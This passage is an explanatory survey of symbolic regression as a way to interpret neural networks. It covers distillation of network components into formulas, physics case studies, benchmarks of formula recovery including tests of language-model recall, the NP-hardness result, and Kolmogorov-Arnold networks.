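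A network that predicts accurately can still yield a wrong law. Tan and colleagues cite experiments by Vafa and others (2025), who trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, on planetary orbits. The networks predicted well, but symbolic regression on their predictions gave different force laws for different samples, none of which was Newton's. Fitting a formula directly to the data is a useful check, because a term that appears only in the formula fitted to the network may come from the network itself.

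### The procedure

In practice, distillation consists of the following steps.

1. Choose the component. It can be the whole network or an inner part, preferably one with few inputs and a clear role. Each output needs its own formula.
2. Reduce the inputs. Remove those that barely affect the component, and combine others into quantities that are likely to matter, such as a distance in place of two sets of coordinates.
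3. Choose the operators, their weights and any limits on nesting, such as a ban on a sine inside another sine.
4. Sample query points and record the component's inputs and outputs there. The studies below used about 5,000 or 6,000 points. Most should resemble real inputs, to avoid the arbitrary outputs that can also distort marginal Shapley values.
5. Run the search, ideally several times with different random seeds.
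6. Pick a formula from the front, using the score and knowledge of the subject.
7. Substitute the formula for the component. Then refit its constants, or train the rest of the network a little further, to reduce the accumulated error.
8. Measure the loss of the whole model on unseen data. Compare it with the original network's loss, and with the loss when the component is simply removed.

The last comparison is easy to forget. If removing a component hardly changes the predictions, almost any formula will seem to replace it successfully.

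The operators determine what formulas the search can find. If an analyst leaves out the sine when fitting the running function, the search could still return a reasonably accurate formula, because the cubic 2.54(x − x³) stays within 0.15 of sin(πx) for x between −1 and 1. But at x = 1.5, the cubic gives −4.76 and the sine gives −1. A longer list of operators avoids such substitutes but makes the search slower. Cranmer recommends choosing operators common in the field, and PySR accepts any user-defined function of one or two numbers.

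### Force laws and dark matter

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) developed this procedure on simulated particles. In the graph network they used, one small network computes a list of numbers, called a message, for every pair of particles. The model adds up the messages arriving at each particle, and a second small network converts the sum into that particle's acceleration. This structure matches the physics, in which the total force on a particle is the sum of the forces from all the others.

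This separation makes the search feasible. If each of two functions could be any of a billion formulas, searching for both together would mean covering 10¹⁸ combinations, while two separate searches would cover a billion formulas each. When Cranmer and colleagues applied a symbolic regression program directly to the positions of six particles, it converged on a meaningless formula that fitted poorly.

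Nothing in the training labels the messages as forces. But Cranmer and colleagues argue mathematically that when a message has as many components as space has dimensions, a perfectly accurate network's messages must be linear mixtures of the true force components. The second network has to give the correct result both for single messages and for their sums, so it can only act linearly on them.

For particles in a plane whose attraction falls as 1/r, the search produced this front for one message component. Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical separations, and m₂ is the mass of the particle sending the message.

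| Complexity | Formula | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −34.8Δx/r² | 31.2 |
| 10 | −15.6m₂Δx/r² | 7.93 |
| 12 | (Δy − 15.6m₂Δx)/r² | 6.96 |
| 14 | (10.7Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 2.48 |
| 16 | (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 0.47 |
| 18 | (4.55m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² − 0.238 | 0.42 |

The formula at complexity 16 has the highest score and the correct form. The numbers 4.59 and −15.5 depend on how this particular network mixed the two directions, so they are not physical constants. The rule is less decisive for the inverse-square law. In the published figures, a formula that omits Δx scores 0.44, while the first to include both separations multiplied by mass scores 0.42, so an analyst who looked only at the top score would miss the dependence on Δx.

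Cranmer and colleagues tested four force laws in two and three dimensions, for a total of eight cases. A network with 100 unrestricted message components never yielded the correct law. Restricting the messages to two or three components, to match the number of spatial dimensions, gave the correct law in all eight cases. Penalizing the size of the messages, which drives most components towards zero, gave it in six. The unrestricted and restricted networks predicted about equally well, so predictive accuracy doesn't show whether a network contains a recoverable formula.

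The study then turned to a problem without a known answer. Dark matter collects in clumps called halos, and the task was to predict how much denser than average the matter around a halo is, using the halo's own properties and those of its neighbours. The data came from one simulation with 215,854 halos. After training with the penalty, only one of the 100 message components still varied noticeably. Symbolic regression on the network's two parts gave

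δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), with eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆dᵢⱼ)^C₇)

where δᵢ is the excess density, M is mass, dᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos and the C's are fitted constants. Its mean absolute error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand, though it has seven constants and the other has three. The fitted exponent C₇ is about 20, so a neighbour's influence drops very steeply beyond a certain distance. The hand-designed formula adds up the masses within a fixed radius, so the two are more alike than they appear.

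Cranmer and colleagues also repeated the work without the roughly 20 per cent of halos in the densest surroundings, and obtained a formula of the same form. On the remaining halos, the network's error was 0.063 and the formula's was 0.081. On the excluded halos, the network's error rose to 0.142, but the formula's rose only to 0.089. This is good evidence that the formula describes the simulation. However, the formula describes the network inaccurately in dense regions, because the two give different predictions there.

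### SymTorch

Applying this procedure to a new network used to require custom code. SymTorch, which Tan and colleagues released in February 2026, automates it for models written in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. The package records the inputs and outputs of any chosen component, passes them to PySR and can replace the component with the resulting formula. Gradients pass through the formula, so the rest of the network can continue training. Most of the PySR searches took 5 to 15 minutes on a laptop.

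Tan and colleagues repeated the force-law experiments in two dimensions, restricting the messages in a new way, by removing the least variable components during training. This method gave the correct general form for all eight message components, if some formulas with a small extra constant or a missing separation are counted as correct. They also explained why the mass of the receiving particle is absent from formulas for gravity-like forces. The first network can compute forces, which the second then divides by mass, or it can compute accelerations directly. Both give the same predictions, so the data cannot determine which one a network will use.

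In another experiment, researchers trained networks on only ten data points, with a penalty for violating a known physical equation. A search for a formula that fit 5,000 outputs of the heat-flow network gave sin(3.144x)·e^(−1.981t), where the exact solution is sin(3.142x)·e^(−1.974t). For a damped oscillator, the formula had the correct damping but a frequency of 19.6 instead of 19.9, and missed a small phase shift. These searches recovered solutions of equations that the researchers had supplied, which is easier than discovering the equations.

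The most demanding physical test used the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions are chaotic. Tan and colleagues converted its three variables into ten measurements and trained a network to compress them back to three and predict their rates of change. On unseen data from the training trajectory, replacing the central part of the network with formulas raised the mean squared error from 8.2 to 15.7, both small relative to a variance of about 8,600. Averaged over 200 new trajectories, the formulas were more accurate than the network. After a linear transformation, they trace the same two-lobed pattern as the Lorenz equations, though the formulas themselves look different because the network learned its own coordinates.

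SymTorch can also explain single predictions with SLIME, a variant of LIME that fits a formula instead of a linear model around one case. In tests on eight datasets, SLIME generally followed the network more closely than LIME, but sometimes neither method was accurate. On California house prices, SLIME's formulas predicted the network's local outputs worse than a constant would in three of the five cases tested. LIME was far worse in all five.

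Fitted formulas were least successful as explanations inside a language model. Tan and colleagues replaced some of the feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which process each position in a text separately. They compressed each layer's inputs to 32 numbers and its outputs to 8, then fitted eight formulas. Replacing one layer made the model 2.4 per cent faster and raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 0.44 from a baseline of 10.8. Removing the layer raised it by 0.57, so the formulas recovered only about a fifth of what the layer contributed. Most of the loss came from the compression, since the original layer did no better when restricted to the compressed numbers. The method may be useful for speeding up models, but eight equations in 32 abstract variables give a reader little insight.

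### Other ways to search

An evolutionary search uses only the target's inputs and outputs, but a network can also show how its function divides into parts. AI Feynman, which Udrescu and Tegmark introduced in 2020, fits a neural network to the data, uses it to test for such divisions, and then solves the smaller problems separately. NestyNet-SR, by Ibata and colleagues, runs similar tests using the network's exact derivatives.

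If a function is a sum of one part in x and another in y, its mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂x∂y is zero everywhere. If it is a product of two such parts, the quantity that vanishes is

f · ∂²f/∂x∂y − (∂f/∂x)(∂f/∂y)

At (0.25, 0.5), the running function has the value 2.60, its derivatives are 5.79 in x and 2.60 in y, and its mixed derivative is 5.79. The value times the mixed derivative is 15.1, and so is the product of the two first derivatives. These products are equal at every other point too, so the search can look for exp(sin(πx)) and exp(y²) separately. Taking the logarithm first would give a sum of sin(πx) and y², which are simpler still. NestyNet-SR tries 15 output transformations, including taking the logarithm and leaving the output unchanged.

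These tests need accurate derivatives. A 10 per cent error in the mixed derivative would leave a difference of 1.5 in the example, and the analyst might wrongly conclude that the function does not factor. A ReLU network is unsuitable because it consists of linear pieces, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and every function would appear to be a sum. Ibata and colleagues therefore designed a network whose mixed derivatives were typically hundreds of times more accurate than those of an ordinary one.

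NestyNet-SR also separates the search for a structure from the fitting of its constants. Suppose the target is 2 sin(3x₀x₁ + 0.4) + 0.1x₂. An ordinary search scores the product x₀x₁ poorly until it has also found the sine and suitable constants. NestyNet-SR fits several standard curves to each candidate, including polynomials, exponentials and sine waves. A sine wave in x₀x₁ leaves an error of only 0.07, while the best cubic and exponential leave about 1.2, so the product scores well immediately. In August 2026, Ibata and colleagues reported that the method exactly recovered all 120 noise-free equations in the AI Feynman benchmark, which no earlier method had done.

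A transformer trained on many synthetic examples can take in data points and write out a skeleton, a formula with placeholders for its constants. Many of these systems process all variables together and often get the role of individual variables wrong. *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* (Morales and Sheppard, 2025) addresses this by querying a trained model to examine one variable at a time. For the running function, the method would hold y at several random values and plot the output against x for each. The curves all have the form c·exp(sin(πx)), each with a different c, and the transformer has to find the skeleton they share. An evolutionary search then merges the skeletons for x and y and fits the constants. In the paper's tests, the method consistently recovered the original structure, unlike six competing methods, and its prediction errors were comparable to theirs or lower.

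Another approach trains a network to write better formulas for one problem at a time. Deep Symbolic Optimization generates a batch of formulas, fits their constants and scores each one by its accuracy. It then trains the network only on the best of the batch, making them more likely, because the goal is one excellent formula rather than a good average. Kunjir, Popova and colleagues (2026), in *New Closed-Form Approximations in Statistical Mechanics Obtained by Symbolic Regression*, compared it with PyOperon, an evolutionary program, on functions whose values they could compute exactly. For the force needed to stretch a polymer such as DNA, the largest relative error was 0.15 per cent with Deep Symbolic Optimization and 0.05 per cent with PyOperon, compared with 17 per cent for a standard formula. For factorials, the largest error of PyOperon's formula was 13,000 times smaller than that of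 the best classical approximation, but Deep Symbolic Optimization recovered the next two levels of the exact mathematical series, so the more accurate program is not always better at finding the true structure.

Language models can replace random mutation. The analyst describes the variables and gives the model the best formulas so far, the model writes new candidates, and a numerical optimiser fits their constants. The model can use knowledge of the field, such as that forces usually weaken with distance. This helps in a real search but complicates any test on famous equations, because the model may reproduce the answer from its training text instead of deriving it from the data.

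## Judging a fitted formula

Researchers judge a fitted formula by four different standards:

- Accuracy: how closely it predicts the outcomes in held-out data, which played no part in the fitting.
- Fidelity: how closely it matches the outputs of the network it is meant to explain.
- Exact recovery: whether it is mathematically the same as the formula that generated the data. An analyst can check this only in a test with a known answer.
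- Extrapolation: how well it predicts outside the range of the data used to fit it.

A formula can do very well on the first two and fail the others.

### Two formulas that agree on the data

Suppose an analyst fits f(x, y) = exp(sin(πx) + y²) using points with x and y between −1 and 1. The part that depends on y is exp(y²), and a ratio of two polynomials comes very close to it:

r(y) = (12 + 6y² + y⁴) / (12 − 6y² + y⁴)

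| y | exp(y²) | r(y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.284 | 1.284 |
| 1 | 2.718 | 2.714 |
| 1.5 | 9.49 | 8.58 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 8,103 | 3.8 |

Replacing exp(y²) with r(y) changes f by at most 0.011 anywhere in the fitted square, where f ranges from 0.37 to 7.39. The rival formula would therefore pass a test on held-out data from the square and match a well-trained network about as closely as the true formula does. But from y = 1.86 onwards, the rival formula falls while f keeps rising.

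More data from the same square would hardly help. If the analyst picks the formula with the smaller squared error, a 95 per cent chance of picking the right one requires about

10.8 × σ²/D

points, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and D is the mean squared difference between the two formulas over the sampled range. Here D is only about 0.0000014, so noise of 0.1 requires about 75,000 points. A single measurement at (0, 2), where the formulas give 54.6 and 13.0, would settle the matter.

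The most informative data sometimes lie away from the edge of the range. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) compares x² with x² + log x. At x = 2 the logarithm makes up 15 per cent of the second formula's value, but at x = 100 it makes up only 0.05 per cent, which a little noise would hide.

A formula's fidelity to the network can conflict with its ability to extrapolate. Far from the training data, a ReLU network's output continues in a straight line, so a formula that is correct there will differ from the network. The more accurate dark matter formula also differed from its network in dense regions.

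### Benchmarks of accuracy and recovery

SRBench, which La Cava and colleagues published in 2021, was the first large comparison of symbolic regression programs. It covered 14 methods. According to *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025), it had 130 problems with a known formula, taken from Feynman's physics lectures and a collection of dynamical systems, and 122 with no known formula. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports criticism that averages over so many problems obscured important differences between methods, and that the uniformly sampled inputs of the Feynman problems did not resemble real measurements.

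The Feynman equations no longer distinguish the best methods from one another when the data contain no noise. Ibata and colleagues recovered all 120 equations, and *InsightSR* (2026), which uses a language model to guide the search, reports recovering 95 per cent.

Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, rebuilt SRBench with 25 methods and 24 datasets, and ran each method 30 times on each dataset. No method was best everywhere. Half of the datasets came from scientific laws or well-known empirical relationships, many with real measurements and few data points. Only one program recovered an established equation, Leavitt's law for the brightness of pulsating stars.

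Several of the wrong formulas were very accurate. For Kepler's law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun to the length of its year, the formula closest to the real one was

1.98 tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78

with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 1.00 after rounding. The data had six points, and both variables were in standard deviations from their means. A tanh curve levels off. With modern figures for the six planets Kepler knew, this one never exceeds 40 years, while Uranus, the next planet out, takes 84.

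Standardising the data may have contributed to this failure. In its natural units, Kepler's law is a^1.5, which has three nodes. After both variables are standardised, it becomes c₁(a + c₂)^1.5 + c₃, which has nine nodes, only one fewer than the tanh formula. An analyst looking for a law should usually keep the original units, or at least rescale without subtracting the mean.

*ERBench* tests exact recovery on 1,000 formulas that its developers keep secret. Entrants receive only data points, in a new random order each time, and get back only average scores. A formula counts as correct if it differs from the true one at most by a constant factor or a constant offset. With default settings, PySR recovered 29 per cent of the formulas and gplearn, an older evolutionary program, 5 per cent. Operon, Deep Symbolic Regression and a pretrained transformer recovered none. The test did not include newer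 methods that use language models or split a problem into parts, so 29 per cent is not an upper limit for current methods.

Kahlmeyer and colleagues also measured partial success by dividing the number of subexpressions that the fitted and correct formulas share by the number of distinct subexpressions across the two. PySR averaged 0.49, but that includes the 29 per cent of its formulas that were right, which should score close to 1. The wrong formulas alone average roughly 0.3, which is less than the half that Kahlmeyer and colleagues infer from the overall average and not far above the 0.25 of an ordinary linear regression. A wrong formula from PySR therefore usually gives little guidance about the correct structure.

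### Discovery or recall

Language models complicate these tests because their training data may include the answers. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, found signs of this on the Feynman problems. The error dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, whereas a real search would be expected to reduce it gradually.

Their benchmark has 239 problems designed to make recall harder. They made 111 of them by solving a Feynman equation for a different variable, so that a former input became the output. They discarded any result that a language model could write down without seeing data. The other 128 combine familiar terms with invented ones. An equation for a chemical reaction rate, for example, might contain the standard term −kA² and the unusual term kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is a concentration. Two experts checked that the equations were plausible.

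As a control, Shojaee and colleagues gave language models the description of each problem but no data. The best model, GPT-4o-mini, found the right form for 7 per cent of the rearranged equations and almost none of the invented ones. With data, the best method found 31.5 per cent of the rearranged equations and about 13.5 per cent of the invented ones, averaged over all four fields and weighted by the number of problems in each. The paper's figure of 28.1 per cent for the invented equations applies only to materials science.

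These figures depend on a lenient definition of success. GPT-4o judged whether two formulas were equivalent after their constants had been removed, and it agreed with human judges in 94.6 per cent of 130 cases. By this standard, exp(sin(2x) + y·y) would count as a correct answer for the running function despite its large error, whereas *ERBench* would reject it.

Numerical scores on the rearranged equations have since risen sharply. *InsightSR* reports predictions within 10 per cent of the correct values for 80 per cent of these equations, up from 50 per cent for the best earlier method. But *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) found that every method it compared still recovered the right form in less than 10 per cent of cases, as judged by GPT-5. *A-SR* (2026) warns that rearranged equations can keep recognisable parts and that problem descriptions can give hints.

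*Learning to Design SR Solvers* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to automatically improve the instructions and workflow of a language-model agent that directs a search program. With three different language models, the agent predicted at least 95 per cent of test points to within 1 per cent on 57 to 65 per cent of the invented equations. PySR alone did so on 33 per cent.

A much simpler method had already done better. Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, used a fixed list of candidate terms, such as powers, sines, exponentials and products of two variables. The method starts with a linear formula, adds the term that most reduces the error, refits all the constants, and repeats this up to five times. It does not use the names or meanings of the variables. Yao and colleagues compared this list with terms proposed by a language model on the 129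 problems Li and colleagues used.

| Candidate terms | Within 1% | Within 0.1% | Nearly exact inside and outside the fitted range | Right structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 77.7% | 62.6% | 39.5% | 19.8% |
| Language model | 49.8% | 30.8% | 13.8% | 8.1% |
| Both | 77.3% | 62.8% | 39.3% | 18.8% |
| Powers and products only | 27.5% | 8.9% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| Powers and products, plus language model | 58.1% | 36.2% | 16.7% | 10.1% |

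At most about a quarter of the fixed list's formulas that predict to within 1 per cent were also judged to have the right structure. The true share may be somewhat higher, because a structure counted as right only if a language model accepted it in all ten separate judgments.

The table also distinguishes discovering a new combination of familiar parts from discovering new parts. The complete equations were new, so no model could have copied them, but nearly all the successes at the 1 per cent level required only familiar parts. The language model made a large difference only when the fixed list lacked those parts. A high score on these problems is therefore not evidence that a language model contributed scientific knowledge.

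Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, measured recall directly. They assembled 118 problems from current research and asked 14 language models to write the best published formula for each, given only a description of the variables. All the models succeeded on 11 problems, and none succeeded on 46. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most formulas, 44 per cent.

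They then altered each published law and let the models run simulated experiments to find the altered version. A score of 50 means finding only the published form, 75 means also finding most of the added terms, and 100 means finding the complete law. GPT-6 averaged 72 and the next best model 59. On the original data, GPT-6's formulas fitted unseen observations about as well as the best published ones. These results are much better than recall alone could produce, though the laws found were often incomplete.

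### What makes a formula hard to recover

Noise hides small differences between formulas. The number of points needed to tell two formulas apart rises with the noise variance, so reducing the noise from 0.1 to 0.01 in the earlier example cuts the number from 75,000 to 750. Even with a noise level of 0.001, only 79 per cent of *InsightSR*'s formulas for the Feynman problems came within 10 per cent of the target values.

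Each additional input enlarges the search. The tree for exp(sin(3.14x) + y·y) has four leaves. With x, y and a constant to choose from, there are 3⁴ = 81 ways to fill them. Adding 18 irrelevant inputs raises this to 21⁴, or 194,481.

Ibata and colleagues remove irrelevant inputs before the search by measuring how steeply the network's output changes with each input across the data. If the slope is negligible everywhere, they drop the input and refit to confirm that the fit is no worse. The search can still confuse correlated inputs. If a column z is nearly a copy of y, exp(sin(πx) + yz) fits almost as well as the correct formula, and the search may return either.

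The length of a formula also affects whether a search recovers it, and more data cannot help if the search never reaches the right formula. On the Feynman problems, Kahlmeyer and colleagues found that PySR recovered nearly all the equations with up to three operators and almost none with more than 13. By contrast, cutting the data from 80 points per input to 5 on 40 of these equations lowered PySR's recovery rate only from 100 to 96.5 per cent.

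An incomplete list of operators can be just as damaging, as Yao and colleagues found when they allowed only powers and products. The range of the inputs matters most for pretrained transformers. Kahlmeyer and colleagues tested three of them on x², and the models' recovery rates fell sharply when the inputs lay outside the range used in training.

### What the NP-hardness proof implies

Virgolin and Pissis proved in 2022 that symbolic regression is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and an NP-hard problem is at least as difficult as every problem in that class. Researchers can prove that a task is NP-hard by showing that a fast method for it would also quickly solve a problem already known to be NP-hard.

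The subset-sum problem with repeats provides a short argument of this kind. Given several positive whole numbers and a target, the task is to decide whether some of the numbers, used as often as needed, add up to the target. Any such puzzle can be turned into a symbolic regression problem:

1. Make a dataset with one row. The inputs are the given numbers and the output is the target.
2. Allow only one operator, addition, and no constants.
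3. Search for a formula with zero error.

Every possible formula is now a sum of inputs, so a perfect formula exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. With the numbers 6, 10 and 15, the formula x₁ + x₂ + x₃ fits a target of 31, but no formula fits a target of 29. Tolerating a small error does not make the task easier, because a sum of whole numbers that misses the target is off by at least 1.

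A fast method that solved every symbolic regression problem would also solve every problem in NP quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. So no practical program is likely to guarantee the best formula in all cases. A search that finds nothing better than a given formula does not prove that nothing better exists, so the analyst should report how long the search ran and which operators it could use.

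The proof concerns the worst case, and its single row of whole numbers is very different from thousands of measurements of a smooth physical law. Many real formulas are short or can be split into small parts, which makes them far easier to find. The proof also doesn't address whether there are enough data to identify the right formula. If two formulas fit the data equally well, the data can't show which is correct, even with unlimited computing power.

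### When a formula is readable

A formula is useful as an explanation if a reader can learn something from it without calculating many values. From exp(sin(πx) + y²), a reader can see that the effect of x repeats every two units, that the sign of y makes no difference, and that the two effects multiply. The version with r(y) gives nearly the same values on the square where it was fitted, but few readers would see from the formula that it eventually turns downwards.

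Long expressions lose this advantage. Aldeia and colleagues list a formula for one set of supernova observations that has 29 nodes and three sines, although there is only one input. A plot of the curve would be easier to understand. A function of ten inputs can't be plotted this way, and a formula with several hundred nodes is hardly more readable than a small network.

No particular number of nodes marks the limit, partly because the count depends on the available operators. Another formula from the same comparison, 0.24 + 1.76 tanh(x), has six nodes. Without tanh, the same curve becomes 2 − 3.52/(exp(2x) + 1), which has ten. A different operator list can therefore change which formulas are on the Pareto front.

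In the original SRBench, each program could supply its own measure of complexity, so the values were not comparable. Aldeia and colleagues counted nodes in a common format instead. They did not simplify the formulas first, because automatic simplification sometimes makes them longer.

Repeated runs can also return different formulas, because the search is random and many expressions are nearly equivalent over the range of the data. If ten runs give ten formulas with similar errors, presenting one of them as the explanation is misleading. It is better to report what the formulas have in common, such as which inputs they use, how they combine those inputs and the direction of each input's effect.

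Ibata and colleagues illustrate this with the observed relation between the acceleration of matter in a galaxy and the acceleration that its visible mass should produce. The program found the right way to combine the contributions of the different kinds of visible mass, but the data were not enough to determine a single formula for the relation itself, so the combination is a firmer result than any one formula.

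### Choosing between rival formulas

Scientists who use symbolic regression can reply that they seldom have to choose a formula by accuracy and length alone. They can also check its units, its behavior in limiting cases and its fit to new data.

A formula must give a result in the right units. It cannot add a length to a mass, and it can take sines and exponentials only of pure numbers. These rules can eliminate many candidates before the search fits any constants. However, almost any formula can satisfy these rules if its constants can have units, so the check is strict only when the analyst limits which constants may have them. For example, the formula for defects in molybdenum disulphide in the previous section contains e⁻ˣ, where x is a distance. This makes sense only if x is multiplied by a hidden constant of 1 per unit of length.

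One can check a formula in limiting cases, where theory already gives the answer. A cooling object, for example, should approach room temperature. Kahlmeyer and colleagues fitted a polynomial to the first 35 minutes of cooling, and for later times it predicted that the object would become colder than the room. Some programs compare a formula with existing theory automatically. AI-Descartes, for example, uses a theorem prover to measure how far a candidate is from any formula that follows from a list of accepted laws.

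Such checks give information that accuracy does not. Huang and colleagues scored formulas for both fit and scientific validity, using requirements drawn from the research papers. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also more valid in only 54 per cent of cases, counting ties as half. In a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist. The models were also poor at choosing among their own candidates. The weaker models proposed formulas as good as those of the leading models but submitted worse ones.

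New data are most useful where the remaining candidate formulas disagree, as f and its rival do at y = 2. An analyst who wants to explain a network can get such data with little effort by running the network at those points, but one who wants to explain the world has to take a new measurement.

This defence is strongest in the physical sciences. A formula fitted to a credit-scoring model usually has no meaningful units to check and few limiting cases that theory can settle. If several formulas remain after the analyst has queried the model at inputs where they differ, the analyst can only choose between them on convenience.

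## Training a Kolmogorov-Arnold network and reading it

Symbolic regression searches for a formula's structure and functions together. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) first learns a set of one-variable curves, which the analyst then tries to match to known functions. The method is named after a theorem about building functions of many variables from functions of one variable.

### The representation theorem

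In 1900 David Hilbert conjectured that some continuous functions of three variables could not be built from functions of two. Vladimir Arnold disproved this in the 1950s, and in 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov proved that functions of one variable are enough, as long as addition is also allowed. Any continuous function of n inputs, each between 0 and 1, has the form

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_{q,p}(x_p) )

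where p runs from 1 to n and q from 1 to 2n + 1. Each inner function φ transforms one input. Each outer function Φ transforms a sum of n such results, and f is the sum of the 2n + 1 outer results. For two inputs this makes ten inner functions and five outer ones.

Multiplication might seem to be an exception, because it combines two inputs without adding them. But

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

With x = 3 and y = 5, the sum is 8 and the difference is −2, so the formula gives (64 − 4)/4 = 15. The inner functions are x, y and −y, and the outer functions are u²/4 and −u²/4, where u is the outer function's input. The formula needs only two of the five terms, and every function is smooth.

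### Is the theorem relevant to networks?

The theorem does not guarantee functions this simple. Girosi and Poggio (1989), in *Representation Properties of Networks*, called the theorem irrelevant to neural networks. A longer memo from the same year, *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning*, gives two reasons. First, the inner functions are very rough, while a network needs smooth ones to generalise and to tolerate noise. Some roughness is unavoidable because certain functions of several variables cannot be built from differentiable functions of one variable, as Anatoli Vitushkin proved in 1954. Second, the outer functions depend on f and can be as complicated as f itself, so they do not fit a network with fixed units and adjustable parameters.

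Schmidt-Hieber (2021), in *The Kolmogorov–Arnold representation theorem revisited*, describes a simpler construction that makes both problems easy to see. For x = 0.27 and y = 0.81, inserting a zero after each digit of x gives 0.2070, and inserting one before each digit of y gives 0.0801. The sum, 0.2871, contains the digits of both inputs, so a single outer function can assign it the right value of f. (Kolmogorov's version needs more terms because its functions must be continuous.) The inner function is full of jumps. As x rises towards 0.5, for example, its transformed value approaches about 0.409 and then jumps to 0.5. The outer function is a lookup table for f, so plotting it would explain nothing.

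Kůrková (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, replied that a network only has to approximate a function. The rough functions in Kolmogorov's proof are limits of staircase-like curves, and an ordinary network can approximate such curves to any desired accuracy. The flat steps of the inner staircases divide the input space into small boxes, and the outer function gives each box a value close to f. The boxes have gaps between them, so the formula uses 2n + 1 terms, each with a shifted grid of boxes. Any point falls into the gaps of at most n grids, so at least n + 1 grids cover it.

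This answers both objections in principle, but the network can be enormous. Kůrková estimated that the second hidden layer needs m²(m + 1)ⁿ units, where m depends on the accuracy required and on how quickly f varies. With m = 21, this is about 213,000 units for two inputs and 10¹⁶ for ten. Schmidt-Hieber constructed a more efficient deep network, in which most of the layers approximate the inner function. Even so, if all we know about f is a limit on how abruptly it changes, the number of parameters that standard methods need still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

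### From two layers to many

In *KAN*, Ziming Liu and colleagues kept the theorem's ingredients, one-variable functions and addition, but allowed any number of layers and any number of nodes in each. This gives up the theorem's guarantee, since nobody knows in advance whether a given function has a smooth form of manageable size. Liu and colleagues argue that functions in science and daily life often have one.

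A KAN layer with inputs xᵢ computes outputs

zⱼ = Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(xᵢ)

where φⱼᵢ is the edge function on the connection from input i to output j. The nodes only add. In an ordinary network, training adjusts the weights on the connections and every unit applies the same fixed curve, whereas in a KAN training adjusts the curves themselves.

The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. A network's shape lists the number of nodes at each stage, so the theorem describes a network of shape [n, 2n + 1, 1]. A KAN with a single layer and one output is an additive model, like those in the first section, and further layers allow interactions between inputs. A [2, 1, 1] network can represent the running example, f(x, y) = exp(sin(πx) + y²), exactly. Its first layer has the edge functions sin(πx) and y², the hidden node adds them, and the last edge applies the exponential. At (0.5, 1), both first-layer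 edges give 1, the hidden node gives 2, and the output is e², or about 7.39.

Extra layers can replace rough functions with smooth ones. The function exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²)) has a smooth form with three layers, which compute squares, then sines, then an exponential. Liu and colleagues suspect that it has no smooth form with two.

### Edge functions and their grids

Each edge function is a weighted sum of a fixed base function and an adjustable curve:

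φ(x) = w_b × x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) + w_s × Σᵢ cᵢBᵢ(x)

The base function is a smoothed version of the ReLU. The sum is a B-spline, a curve made of polynomial pieces, usually cubic, that join smoothly. Each Bᵢ is a bump that is zero outside a few neighbouring intervals, so adjusting the coefficient cᵢ changes the curve only in those intervals. Training starts with the splines close to zero, so most of each edge's output initially comes from the base function. Because a spline covers only a limited range, the software moves the spline's grid during training to match the values that reach the edge.

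A spline of order k on G intervals has G + k coefficients, where k = 3 for cubic pieces. A network with L layers of N nodes has N²L edges, so it has on the order of N²L(G + k) parameters, compared with N²L for an ordinary network of the same shape. With cubic splines on five intervals, each edge has eight spline coefficients instead of one weight. KANs can still be smaller overall because they often need far fewer nodes.

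The number of intervals controls how much detail a curve can have, and an analyst can increase it without restarting training. In this process, called grid refinement, the analyst fits a spline on the finer grid to the existing curve by least squares, then continues training. Liu and colleagues tried it on a [2, 5, 1] network with 1,000 samples of the running function, raising the number of intervals in stages from 3 to 1,000.

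The training error dropped after almost every refinement, but the error on new data eventually rose again. It was lowest at about G = 50. The network has 15 edges and therefore about 15G parameters, which equals the number of samples at G ≈ 67. A [2, 1, 1] network has only three edges, so it could use a much finer grid before overfitting, and it reached a lower error. Finding the smallest suitable shape therefore helps with both accuracy and reading the result.

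### Reading the running function

An analyst who does not know the formula cannot choose [2, 1, 1] in advance, so Liu and colleagues start with a larger network than necessary and shrink it. For the running example they use [2, 5, 1], which is also the shape the theorem gives for two inputs.

**1. Train with penalties.** The size of an edge function, |φ|₁, is the average of |φ(x)| over the training data, and the size of a layer, |Φ|₁, is the sum over its edges. The entropy of a layer measures how evenly its edges share that total:

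S(Φ) = −Σ (|φ|₁/|Φ|₁) × log(|φ|₁/|Φ|₁)

Training minimises

prediction error + λ × (μ₁ Σ |Φ|₁ + μ₂ Σ S(Φ))

where the sums run over layers, μ₁ and μ₂ are usually 1, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalties.

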